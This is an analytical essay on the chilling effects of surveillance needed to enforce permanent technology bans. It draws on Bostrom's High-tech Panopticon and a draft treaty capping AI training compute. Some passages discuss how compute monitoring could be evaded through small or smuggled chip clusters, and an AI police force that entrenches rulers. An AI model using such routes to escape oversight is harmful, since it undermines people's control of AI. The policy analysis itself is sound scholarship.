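# Chilling effects of the surveillance needed to enforce permanent technology bans

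## Permanent bans and the surveillance proposed to enforce them

A permanent technology ban is a worldwide prohibition on developing or using a technology, meant to last indefinitely. Its advocates have in mind technologies that a handful of people could use to kill a large part of humanity. One successful violation, anywhere and at any time, would defeat the ban's purpose, so enforcers need a way to find violators before they succeed, and the most discussed proposal is to monitor everyone.

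Nearly everyone monitored would be breaking no rule. Lawyers and social scientists call it a chilling effect when a rule or a form of monitoring aimed at one thing deters lawful conduct of another kind. For example, a chemist might drop a legal project because the purchases could look suspicious, or a citizen might stay away from a legal meeting because somebody may be keeping a list. It is unclear whether enforcing a permanent ban would deter dissent, unorthodox research and new social movements in this way, and whether narrower monitoring could enforce the ban equally well without deterring them.

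Much of the debate goes back to Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which described both the danger and the surveillance that might contain it. Bostrom was then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival.

### The urn and the vulnerable world

Bostrom compares human creativity to pulling balls out of an urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of those drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back. He uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies, so a system built to suppress black balls could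 also target ideas.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The condition has three parts:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
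2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It lacks a reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks even people who distrust state surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent destruction on that scale. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

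Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, irritated by a newspaper report in which Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. He calls this scenario "easy nukes" and considers possible attempts to contain it, one after another.

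Secrecy fails early because Szilard cannot give his colleagues a reason to stop publishing without spreading knowledge of the danger. Suppose the United States then bans nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. It has to close university physics departments and push out their staff and students, but it cannot tell the public why, since the reason is itself an information hazard (a risk that arises from spreading true information). The excluded physicists try to guess the secret. Some guess right, some of those tell their friends, and an opponent of the ban may publish it on principle. Bostrom cites a real case of such publication from the late 1970s, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published hydrogen bomb secrets despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, held that secrecy itself shielded the nuclear establishment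 from politics.

The remaining option is to control materials. Metal is too widespread to eliminate, but a frightened government might ban glassmaking and seize batteries and magnets. It would enforce these measures with paid informants, frequent home raids, continuous digital monitoring and perhaps execution on the spot. Bostrom presents this as the optimistic outcome, the alternative being a collapse of order in which factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

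Easy nukes is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups. In the other types he describes, powerful states may gain an incentive to strike first, millions of people may each do a little damage that adds up to catastrophe, or a technology may carry a hidden risk. Watching individuals does little about a state that wants to strike first, and it is unnecessary where the authorities can hold polluters to account afterwards, as with carbon emissions. The case for pervasive surveillance therefore applies mainly to Type-1 technologies, and a ban on another kind of technology would need a different justification.

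### Why punishment is not enough

Ordinary criminal law fails to prevent a good deal of crime. The threat of prison deters many would-be murderers, the police catch some of those who kill anyway, and society survives the murders that still happen. If the banned technology were a black ball, society would not survive the violations that the law failed to prevent.

Bostrom calls people who would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might be hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, which would be over 8,300 in a world of about 8.3 billion. Certain capture would not deter them because they already accept the harm to themselves, and with the most destructive technologies, one such person would be enough to cause mass destruction.

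Reducing the number of willing destroyers, the "apocalyptic residual", would also help little. Bostrom estimates that halving it might cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. The reasoning is that nobody knows how destructive the next such technology will be, so the number of willing destroyers needed for a catastrophe might be one, ten, a thousand or a million, and each tenfold band is about equally likely. As a rough calculation, with 8,300 such people in the world, catastrophe follows if the number needed lies anywhere in the first 3.9 tenfold bands (the base-10 logarithm of 8,300). Halving their number to 4,150 lowers this to 3.6 bands, a reduction of about 8 per cent, which is within Bostrom's range.

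Other defences also have gaps, since other people will rediscover suppressed information and controls on materials fail when the ingredients are already widely available. The remaining option is interception, which requires states to watch their citizens closely enough to stop anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom grants that its feasibility depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from conduct that nobody wants to prohibit. The last condition matters most for chilling effects, because where dangerous preparations look like ordinary chemistry or coding, the monitors must watch ordinary chemists and coders, and sometimes question them in person.

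### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates what intensive surveillance could look like with a system that works in stages. He calls it the High-tech Panopticon, after the prison design in which a hidden guard can see into every cell.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a surveillance system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI programs classify the wearer's activity in real time from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. The software relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens, only if it detects something suspicious.

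The officer's mildest response is to speak to the wearer through the tag and ask for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Arrest or some other penalty follows in the small fraction of cases where the wearer persists after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where other sensors monitor them instead, which includes most indoor spaces and motor vehicles.

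Bostrom includes privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and the system can withhold faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. AI programs and human supervisors monitor the officers to prevent abuse. In one of his variants, a panel of 100 random citizens could view an anonymized clip, and the authorities would receive the full version only if at least ten voted for further investigation. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tags.

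These protections limit who sees the footage but not what the tags collect, which is nearly everything. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because the cameras would show them what people typed and what appeared on their screens. Secure messaging programs would therefore not protect dissidents from this surveillance.

Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year falls to around US$140, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Whether it would depends on how output is measured. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) gives one measure that converts national incomes at market exchange rates and another that converts them at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries.

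| Year | People | Yearly cost at US$140 each | Share of output, market rates | Share of output, purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.7 billion | US$1.08 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | US$1.16 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |

When the paper appeared, the claim held only at purchasing power parity. By 2026 it holds on both measures, though at market rates it would fail if the price reached US$152 a head. Inflation alone would push the price past that level if the US$140 is in 2019 dollars, since American consumer prices rose by more than a fifth in the five years after 2019. This makes little difference to the argument, because governments that want the system badly enough can afford roughly 1 per cent of world output, and Bostrom expects savings on ordinary crime to cover the cost.

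In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an undated podcast interview recorded after his later book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom says that security agencies have been able to record everybody's telephone calls for decades, but needed a human analyst to review what any one person had said. He thinks current AI tools could analyse what a whole population says and writes, including what people think of the government. He adds that a state could combine this with a scoring system that penalizes people for the wrong opinions.

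Political will is harder to forecast. Bostrom imagines society adopting such surveillance either gradually, through a series of convenient forms of monitoring that leave only a small last step, or suddenly, after a shock. He suggests that after the loss of several cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A public willing to accept that is unlikely to worry that surveillance has deterred some people from going to meetings.

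### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom himself warns that people who believe everything they say and do is "on the record" might become "more guarded and blandly conventional", keeping to a standard script for fear of an outraged mob or a permanent mark against their names. He also writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity. He adds that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better one.

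He gives these points one paragraph and does not estimate their size. He says he is brief because the downsides are already well known, and that his silence should not suggest they are weak. He also sees possible gains, including less crime, milder punishments and more trust between strangers. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, he compares a benign version to a village or a kibbutz, where everybody knows how everybody else behaves and a cheat cannot just move on to the next victim. But unconventional people also leave villages, which makes the comparison less reassuring than he intends.

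Bostrom's 2019 paper gives a reason for building these capacities but "offers no judgment about the overall balance". He says the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. A critic of the proposal, in an exchange about *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, agrees that Bostrom's argument is "pro-tanto", offering one consideration among several, and not "all things considered".

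After Bostrom presented the idea in a TED talk in April 2019, Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, covered it under a less careful headline, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. Bostrom told the reporter that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but observes that a general capacity to survive black balls would require it. He also spoke of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". In the later podcast he says that he chose the name "freedom tag" to stress the device's Orwellian character, that his gut sympathies lie with individuals against the state apparatus, and that on reflection he is "more on the agnostic end". In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan*, an interview online by February 2026, he judged AI and biotechnology to be "still at least a little bit off" from the point at which they could destroy civilization.

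### What permanence adds, and who enforces

Bostrom calls a permanent halt to technology in general unrealistic and thinks that lasting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, but he favours giving up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. The case for making a ban permanent comes from his account of how vulnerabilities end. A dangerous period ends when somebody develops an affordable defence or when civilization loses the ability to build the weapon. If neither happens, the world is "permanently vulnerable", and a moratorium meant to last until a defence exists will never end, so the monitoring that enforces it has to continue indefinitely.

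Enforcing a ban on development would also require broader surveillance than Bostrom's Panopticon needs. His system is meant to stop people from carrying out destructive acts, and he argues that, together with strong global governance, it would make continued research safe. If the research were banned too, monitors would have to look for people who are reading, calculating and experimenting, most of whom mean no harm. The ban would also have to be enforced in every country, leaving nowhere for people who want to live unwatched. For a pathogen that could kill billions, Bostrom would regard a state that refused surveillance on grounds of personal freedom or a constitutional right to privacy as delinquent, comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates.

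Officials or an AI system might enforce a ban, and the choice affects how the ban could go wrong. Officials can make mistakes, take bribes and persecute their enemies, but they can also use discretion, leak evidence of abuse, refuse an order, or lose their jobs after an election. Their time costs money, so someone has to decide whom to watch. The High-tech Panopticon still relies on officials, because an officer makes the decisions after software does the sorting.

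An AI enforcer would make the decision and carry it out. It could apply the same rule for centuries without fatigue or a change of government, which is attractive to anyone who wants a ban to last. But it would apply a mistaken rule just as steadily unless its designers had left people a way to change it. Bostrom touches on this subject only in a note to the 2019 paper, where he imagines a "highly centralized AI police force" that could reliably suppress any resistance. Rulers who now turn on their own populations risk revolt and economic collapse. With such a force, and robots to do the work, they would have less to fear from either. They might also have less reason to kill, he adds, since the machines would keep them in power anyway, but people would still have very little protection for their political freedom.

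### The argument against enforcement

The worry about chilling effects can be stated as an argument with five premises. Its conclusion is that the surveillance has a drawback, not that it should be prohibited, so someone who thought a black ball likely could accept every step and still want the tags.

1. A permanent ban on a sufficiently dangerous technology requires pervasive monitoring, because a few undeterrable people are enough to defeat it.
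2. Pervasive monitoring deters people from lawful conduct as well as from violations.
3. The loss falls mainly on dissent, unorthodox research and new social movements, which begin with small numbers of people doing things that others find suspect.
4. Narrowing the monitoring cannot avoid the loss, either because narrow monitoring would miss violations or because people would not believe that it was narrow.
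5. Permanence makes the loss worse, because the deterrence accumulates over generations and weakens the critics and researchers who might show that the ban was a mistake.

Therefore, as long as a society enforces such a ban, it gives up part of its ability to criticize itself, make discoveries and change course.

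## How much monitoring a permanent ban requires

Governments already enforce some bans on dangerous technologies without watching everybody. Nuclear inspectors visit reactors and enrichment plants, chemical weapons inspectors visit factories, and neither group has much reason to care what ordinary citizens do at home. The amount of monitoring a ban requires therefore depends on more than how dangerous the technology is. The first premise, that a ban on a sufficiently dangerous technology requires pervasive monitoring, holds only for some technologies, and inspectors may lose the ability to control others while the ban is still in force.

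### What sets the reach of monitoring

The amount of monitoring a permanent ban requires depends most on whether the banned activity has a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine or supplier that the activity needs and that inspectors can watch instead of watching people. Plutonium is a chokepoint for nuclear weapons. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, bombs can be made with glass, which every house has in its windows, so the government ends up raiding homes.

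Where no chokepoint exists, enforcers have to watch everyone capable of the act, so it becomes important how many capable people there are. Suppose that N people could carry it out, that a share w of them would want to, and that enforcers stop a share c of the attempts. If each willing person tries once, the expected number of successes is

N × w × (1 − c).

If one person in a million is willing, as Bostrom guesses, and everybody in the world were capable, 8,300 people would try. Limiting the successes to 100 would mean stopping 98.8 per cent of the attempts, and limiting them to one would mean stopping 99.99 per cent. A permanent ban has to achieve this with every new generation. If only 10,000 specialists were capable, the expected number of attempts would be 0.01, and there would be little point in watching anyone else.

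The world can absorb fewer successful violations of a ban when each one does more damage. Bostrom compares two hypothetical weapons, either of which a semi-skilled team of five could build in a year. The first is a bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably escape it, and he doubts that it would threaten civilization. The second is a biological agent that kills billions of people from a single release. He expects this agent to destroy civilization within a few years, though it is no easier to make.

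How much monitoring a ban requires also depends on whether preparations are slow, visible and unlike permitted work, which are Bostrom's conditions for interception. When a team works for a year in a rented laboratory, a supplier or neighbour has time to report it, but the police have only a few hours to stop someone who can do the work in an afternoon at a kitchen sink.

### From fissile material to easy nukes

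Nuclear weapons are the easiest case for inspectors. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) retells a remark by Ted Taylor, who designed such weapons for the United States. Taylor said that a crude bomb with a better than even chance of knocking down the World Trade Center would take about a dozen kilos of plutonium oxide powder, some high explosive and a few things from a hardware store. Policing hardware stores to prevent this would be impossible, but it is also unnecessary because the powder is hard to make.

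The International Atomic Energy Agency can therefore concentrate on places. It monitors over 700 declared facilities with some 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which studies earlier treaties as models for a ban on advanced AI. The system has failed several times, though so far without catastrophe. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too.

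Chemical weapons are harder to control because many of the ingredients have peaceful uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts a list of precursor chemicals and requires states to declare their weapons factories. States have declared 97, and inspectors have verified that most of them were destroyed. Any member may also request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, which reaches much further into private industry than a reactor inspection does. The treaty does not need to catch every violator, though, because a single nerve gas attack can kill many people without endangering civilization.

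Large-scale AI training depends on a supply chain almost as narrow as plutonium's. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the advanced logic chips used in AI hardware, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced of them. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains why computing power became so convenient to regulate. Few companies could afford enough of it to build a leading model, the amount they used gave an early indication of what the model might be able to do, and the machines were physical objects that people could find and count.

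| Activity | Chokepoint | Who could do it | Failures the world could absorb | What enforcers must watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium, highly enriched uranium | States, perhaps a rich terrorist group | A few | Several hundred facilities |
| Chemical weapons | Some precursor chemicals | States and some small groups | Many | Factories, stocks and trade |
| Training superintelligent AI with 2025 methods | Advanced chips | Skilled teams with thousands of chips | None, in the view of Scher and colleagues | Data centres and chip factories |
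| Easy nukes | None | Almost anybody | Perhaps dozens of cities | Everybody |

How much monitoring a ban requires depends on facts about the technology that nobody chose. Kembery quotes Emilio Segrè, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, to the effect that all the wartime planning would have come to nothing if a few nuclear measurements had differed by a factor of two. Similar facts determine whether a ban can rely on inspectors at factory gates, and for AI those facts change from year to year.

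### A worked case: the draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building it. The ban has no end date, but Scher and colleagues want governments to lift it once researchers have shown for years that they can solve the problem of controlling such systems. That could take decades, and until then the ban would have to work as well as a permanent one.

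The drafters would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They limit computation as a substitute, counting the arithmetic operations in a training run, which is the process that sets a model's internal parameters:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
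- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without telling anybody.

For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the best available in August 2025. The ban would have forbidden some training that companies had already done.

A second rule in the draft requires any computing cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips to be housed at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about US$500,000 in 2025, and very few private individuals own that many.

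The limit on undeclared clusters reinforces the limit on training. At the numerical precision the drafters assume, an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job uses about half of that capacity. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster a group may leave undeclared, therefore deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. They would need only 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations, but 731 days, or two years, to reach the forbidden threshold of 10²⁴.

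When first signed, such a ban would leave nearly all personal computers alone. Hobbyists could train small models, companies could keep running their existing models in monitored data centres, and inspectors would mostly examine machines. If the numbers never changed, AI would be a counterexample to the first premise.

Even then, finding the smaller clusters would be intrusive. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Satellites can identify the big sites by their buildings, power lines and waste heat. A cluster of 16 chips draws about 11 kilowatts and fits in a back room, so the drafters turn to sales records, interviews, whistleblowers, undercover purchases and surveillance of the black market. They allow two years for the search for clusters of this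 size, and give the time needed to find a single chip as "never".

The drafters estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Even 100,000 would make up more than 6,000 clusters of the largest size that the draft leaves unmonitored.

### The shrinking threshold

AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Scher and colleagues assume that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The next table applies that rate to a model that needs 10²⁴ operations when the ban begins.

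| Years after the start | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s | Number of H100s that would take two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 731 days | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 244 days | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 0.07 |

After three years, the training job that originally took two years takes 27 days. Shortly after the fourth year, it needs fewer than 10²² operations, and from then on a group could train the model without reporting anything or breaking either rule. The coalition could lower its limits, but to preserve the original two-year delay it would have to ban unmonitored clusters of even one H100 by the third year. The drafters chose a limit of 16 partly because they thought lower limits would be increasingly hard to enforce.

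Falling prices make the problem worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from algorithms, this would mean that after three years, the price of hardware able to finish the forbidden job in two years would fall from US$500,000 to about US$8,400. A keen hobbyist could afford that, although the calculation ignores the possibility that a large model may not fit in the memory of a single chip.

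The threefold rate is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study of language models. Kembery reports that the study found efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.9 to 4.8. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times, the two-year job would take 12 days after one year.

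Other evidence suggests a much slower rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that the earlier study estimated for 2012 to 2023. The researchers removed the period's main innovations from small models, individually and together, and measured how much more computation the models then needed. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the researchers estimated that others described in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining improvement came from changes that help only in large training runs, mainly the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

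A gain of less than 100 times over 11 years is at most about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, it would take about eight years before 16 chips could finish the job in 27 days. This slower rate may not apply directly, since the models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and a run of 10²⁴ operations is vastly larger. But as the forbidden run gets smaller, it gets closer to the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues found the least progress, so the later rows of the table are probably too pessimistic.

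For a ban with no end date, the rate of progress mainly determines when the problem arises. It would never arise if dangerous capabilities required some minimum amount of computation, whatever the algorithm, and Kembery allows that progress may hit a ceiling. Scher and colleagues think there is plenty of room for further progress. People learn from far less data than present AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

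### Ordinary computers or research

As the threshold shrinks, the coalition must either extend monitoring to ordinary computers or stop the research that makes them dangerous. Scher and colleagues reject extending the monitoring. They are not sure that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and they think it would be wrong even if it worked. Barnett, who also helped draft the agreement, writes that controls on computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

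The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training and better chips, and has governments keep track of the people who might do it. This shifts the monitoring from owners of home computers to scientists. The drafters believe that only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced work, and they estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They also estimate that millions or even tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. How many of them need watching depends on how hard the next important idea is to find.

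New ideas can't be controlled at a single chokepoint. The drafters concede that a few researchers with commonly available hardware might develop an entirely different kind of machine intelligence. Even within the current approach, the 2024 efficiency study estimated that one invention, the transformer, produced a 7.2-fold saving in computation, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. If a small group made a comparable discovery in secret, the coalition's thresholds would be out of date before it learned of the discovery.

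Other advances would widen the monitoring beyond buildings. Barnett suggests that if developers learned to train one large model across many small clusters, each of legal size, internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer.

A dangerous model that already exists poses an even harder problem. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, Barnett notes, but running it takes only a few. Its parameters are a file that anybody can copy, and a government that deleted its own copy could not prove to a rival that no others remained. Enforcers would have to find the small clusters that could run such a model and check what they were doing. The draft permits existing models because, in August 2025, the drafters did not think running them would bring superintelligence much closer. That permission would become untenable once a model could do much of AI research by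 itself, since it could then search for the forbidden improvements without any human researcher for enforcers to interview.

The first premise is therefore a better description of how a ban on AI may end up than of how it would begin. As long as dangerous training needs thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can monitor those chips. To keep that true indefinitely, they would have to control research that could reduce the number of chips needed. If that control failed, they would have to monitor everybody's computers.

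### Doubts about pervasive monitoring

Some critics think the premise exaggerates how many people need stopping. Hardly anybody wants to kill a large part of humanity, and those who do may be bad at organising difficult projects. Groups that use violence for political purposes may also settle for less than destruction. Bostrom's figure of one person in a million is not based on a survey.

In reply, Bostrom can point to al-Qaeda and to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. The fact that nobody has yet destroyed civilization is also not very reassuring, because until now the means have been very hard to get. Still, the critics are right about technologies that demand rare skills. Bostrom observes that when a dangerous biological technique first appears, perhaps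 only the staff of certain laboratories can use it, and screening them could reduce the risk for several years.

The objection is weak when applied to a ban on AI, because someone could train a forbidden model without wishing to harm anyone. Barnett expects strong incentives to build such models because they would be so useful, and he expects people to disagree about how dangerous they are. Potential violators include ambitious companies and governments as well as the "apocalyptic residual".

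More fundamentally, technologies as destructive as Bostrom imagines may not be possible. Nielsen calls them "recipes for ruin", meaning simple and cheap procedures that could end humanity or do catastrophic damage and that are nearly impossible to govern. He defines the "friendly world hypothesis", a rough opposite of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, as the claim that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its own extinction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum, with many positions in between.

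Nielsen says he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life but has come to doubt it. He imagines a planet to show how a danger could stay hidden. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once their chemists learn to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, they can start one that burns the sand, draws more oxygen from the carbon dioxide and spreads across the planet. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry, but the example shows that a long record of safety may reflect ignorance. It gives no estimate of how likely such a danger is on Earth, and he does not think anyone could test the friendly-world hypothesis in the usual way.

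In a friendly world, no technology would be dangerous enough to justify pervasive monitoring, so governments could do without both the monitoring and the ban, though a ban would be no easier to enforce. Whether the world is friendly matters most to the proposal to build surveillance in advance, against inventions that nobody has yet made. Bostrom argues for considering this because the warning might be only hours or days, for example if a blogger explained how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. A state could build the system and leave most of it switched off, though he admits that merely having it would make oppression more likely. In a friendly world, people would take that risk without any benefit. A ban on a known technology gives less reason to take it, since the enforcers can start by looking for that technology's chokepoints.

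Defence is a more practical alternative. Nielsen stresses that the destructive power of a technology depends on its surroundings as well as on physics. Fire does less harm in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and whether a new germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. Better air filters, faster vaccines and earlier detection of outbreaks could make a biological attack less deadly without anyone having to watch the attacker.

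Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks will remain much cheaper than the defence against them, and that even a defence that eventually succeeds may come too late. For example, it may one day be possible to secure every important computer system, but AI capable of attacking those systems could arrive first. They think advanced AI is bound to produce at least one weapon that is too hard to defend against. That is a prediction about technologies nobody has seen, and it deserves less confidence than they give it. Partial defence can also help. Suppose that an engineered disease would kill three billion people and that better preparation reduces the toll to 300 million. That would still be an unprecedented catastrophe, but it is well below Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for the devastation of civilization. Enforcers need to watch far fewer people if civilization can survive one missed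 attack.

Partial measures may achieve more than the High-tech Panopticon implies, and Bostrom lists several for biology. Governments could track key materials and equipment, monitor scientists inside laboratories, check the backgrounds of staff who do certain experiments, make suppliers verify their customers, and protect whistleblowers. They could also discourage amateur genetic engineering by requiring licences. Bostrom also suggests that instead of people being free to buy their own DNA synthesis machines, a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order.

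This last measure would create a chokepoint by law where the technology does not provide one. Biologists would give up some privacy when ordering DNA, and other people would notice nothing. That is a far smaller intrusion than a camera around every neck, and it may be enough for present-day biology. But Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some of the possible dangers and may not last. Those companies remain a chokepoint only while synthesis machines are difficult to build. If an amateur could assemble one from common parts, the government would have to search private homes for machines or restrict the research that was making them easier to build.

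## Why monitoring deters people who break no rule

Some people who never meant to violate a ban may change what they do because they are being monitored, whether the monitoring covers a few thousand biologists or everyone who owns a computer. Lawyers first attributed this to fear of punishment, and later writers added fear of exposure and the wish to fit in. Whether more accurate monitoring would remove the problem under a permanent ban depends on which explanation is right.

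### What counts as a chilling effect

The term "chilling effect" comes from American constitutional law. Paul Freund used it in a law review article in 1951, and over the next two decades the Supreme Court invoked the idea to strike down anti-communist laws. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave the first comprehensive account. He defined an activity as chilled when fear of punishment deters people from taking part in it. The punishment may be prison, a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a government benefit. He set aside "benign deterrence" and concentrated on the "invidious" chilling of activity that the constitution protects. Youn (2013) adds that the deterrence is an indirect effect of government action.

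Suppose a state bans work on a certain class of engineered viruses. A chilling effect occurs when a virologist drops a permitted study of influenza because her orders for materials might look suspicious. No official has done anything to her, and none is likely to find out that she planned the study. This differs from intended deterrence, in which a would-be poisoner gives up because the police would notice. It also differs from censorship, such as a court stopping a journal from printing a lawful paper about viruses, and from direct repression, such as the police arresting lawful critics of the ban.

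Governments can also chill people deliberately. Between 1917 and 1921, two-thirds of American states passed intentionally vague sedition laws to frighten labour unions, according to *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the opening chapter of a 2025 book by the Canadian legal scholar Jonathon Penney. Repressing people with vague laws takes little effort. A permanent ban might have the same effect even if the officials enforcing it are honest and don't want to silence anybody.

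### Fear of punishment

Schauer regarded his subject as a branch of decision theory, and his account fits in a short formula. A person does a lawful act only if

B > p × L + d.

Here B is what the person gains from the act, p is the chance (as that person sees it) that the monitor will wrongly flag it, and L is the loss that would follow. The last term, d, is the discomfort of being watched. Schauer's account has no such term, but it is hard to leave out when the monitor is a camera worn around the neck. L can be large even for people who are eventually cleared, because they have to pay lawyers and may lose months of work. Schauer's central point is that p is above zero even for people who know they are within the law, because legal processes make mistakes and a court may decide against them.

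Suppose the influenza study is worth US$1,000 to the virologist, in career prospects and interest. She puts the chance of a false alarm at 1 per cent, the loss from an investigation at US$80,000 and her discomfort at US$300. The expected cost of doing the study is then US$1,100, so she drops it.

Dropping the study is sensible from her own point of view, but most of the benefit of research goes to other people, such as the scientists who build on it and the patients they treat. If the study would have been worth US$50,000 to them and US$1,000 to her, society has lost US$51,000 of benefits to avoid an expected cost of US$1,100. The same holds for a political argument that helps its readers more than its writer. Monitored people give up inquiry too easily because they bear nearly all of the risk and receive only a small part of the gain.

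American free speech law partly takes this into account. The Texas Law Review article *Chill* (2026) explains that under the "overbreadth" doctrine, a person may challenge a law that restricts too much speech even if the state could properly apply it to them. The reasoning is that people frightened into silence may never go to court, and that the public loses what they would have said. A state enforcing a ban could also lower L directly by compensating everyone it wrongly investigates.

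The formula also implies that raising L would deter people with jobs, families and reputations, but not Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". Harsher penalties for suspicious conduct would therefore mostly affect people who were never dangerous. An enforcer facing opponents it cannot deter would do better to rely on interception and keep the penalties for mistakes and minor breaches low.

### Unclear boundaries

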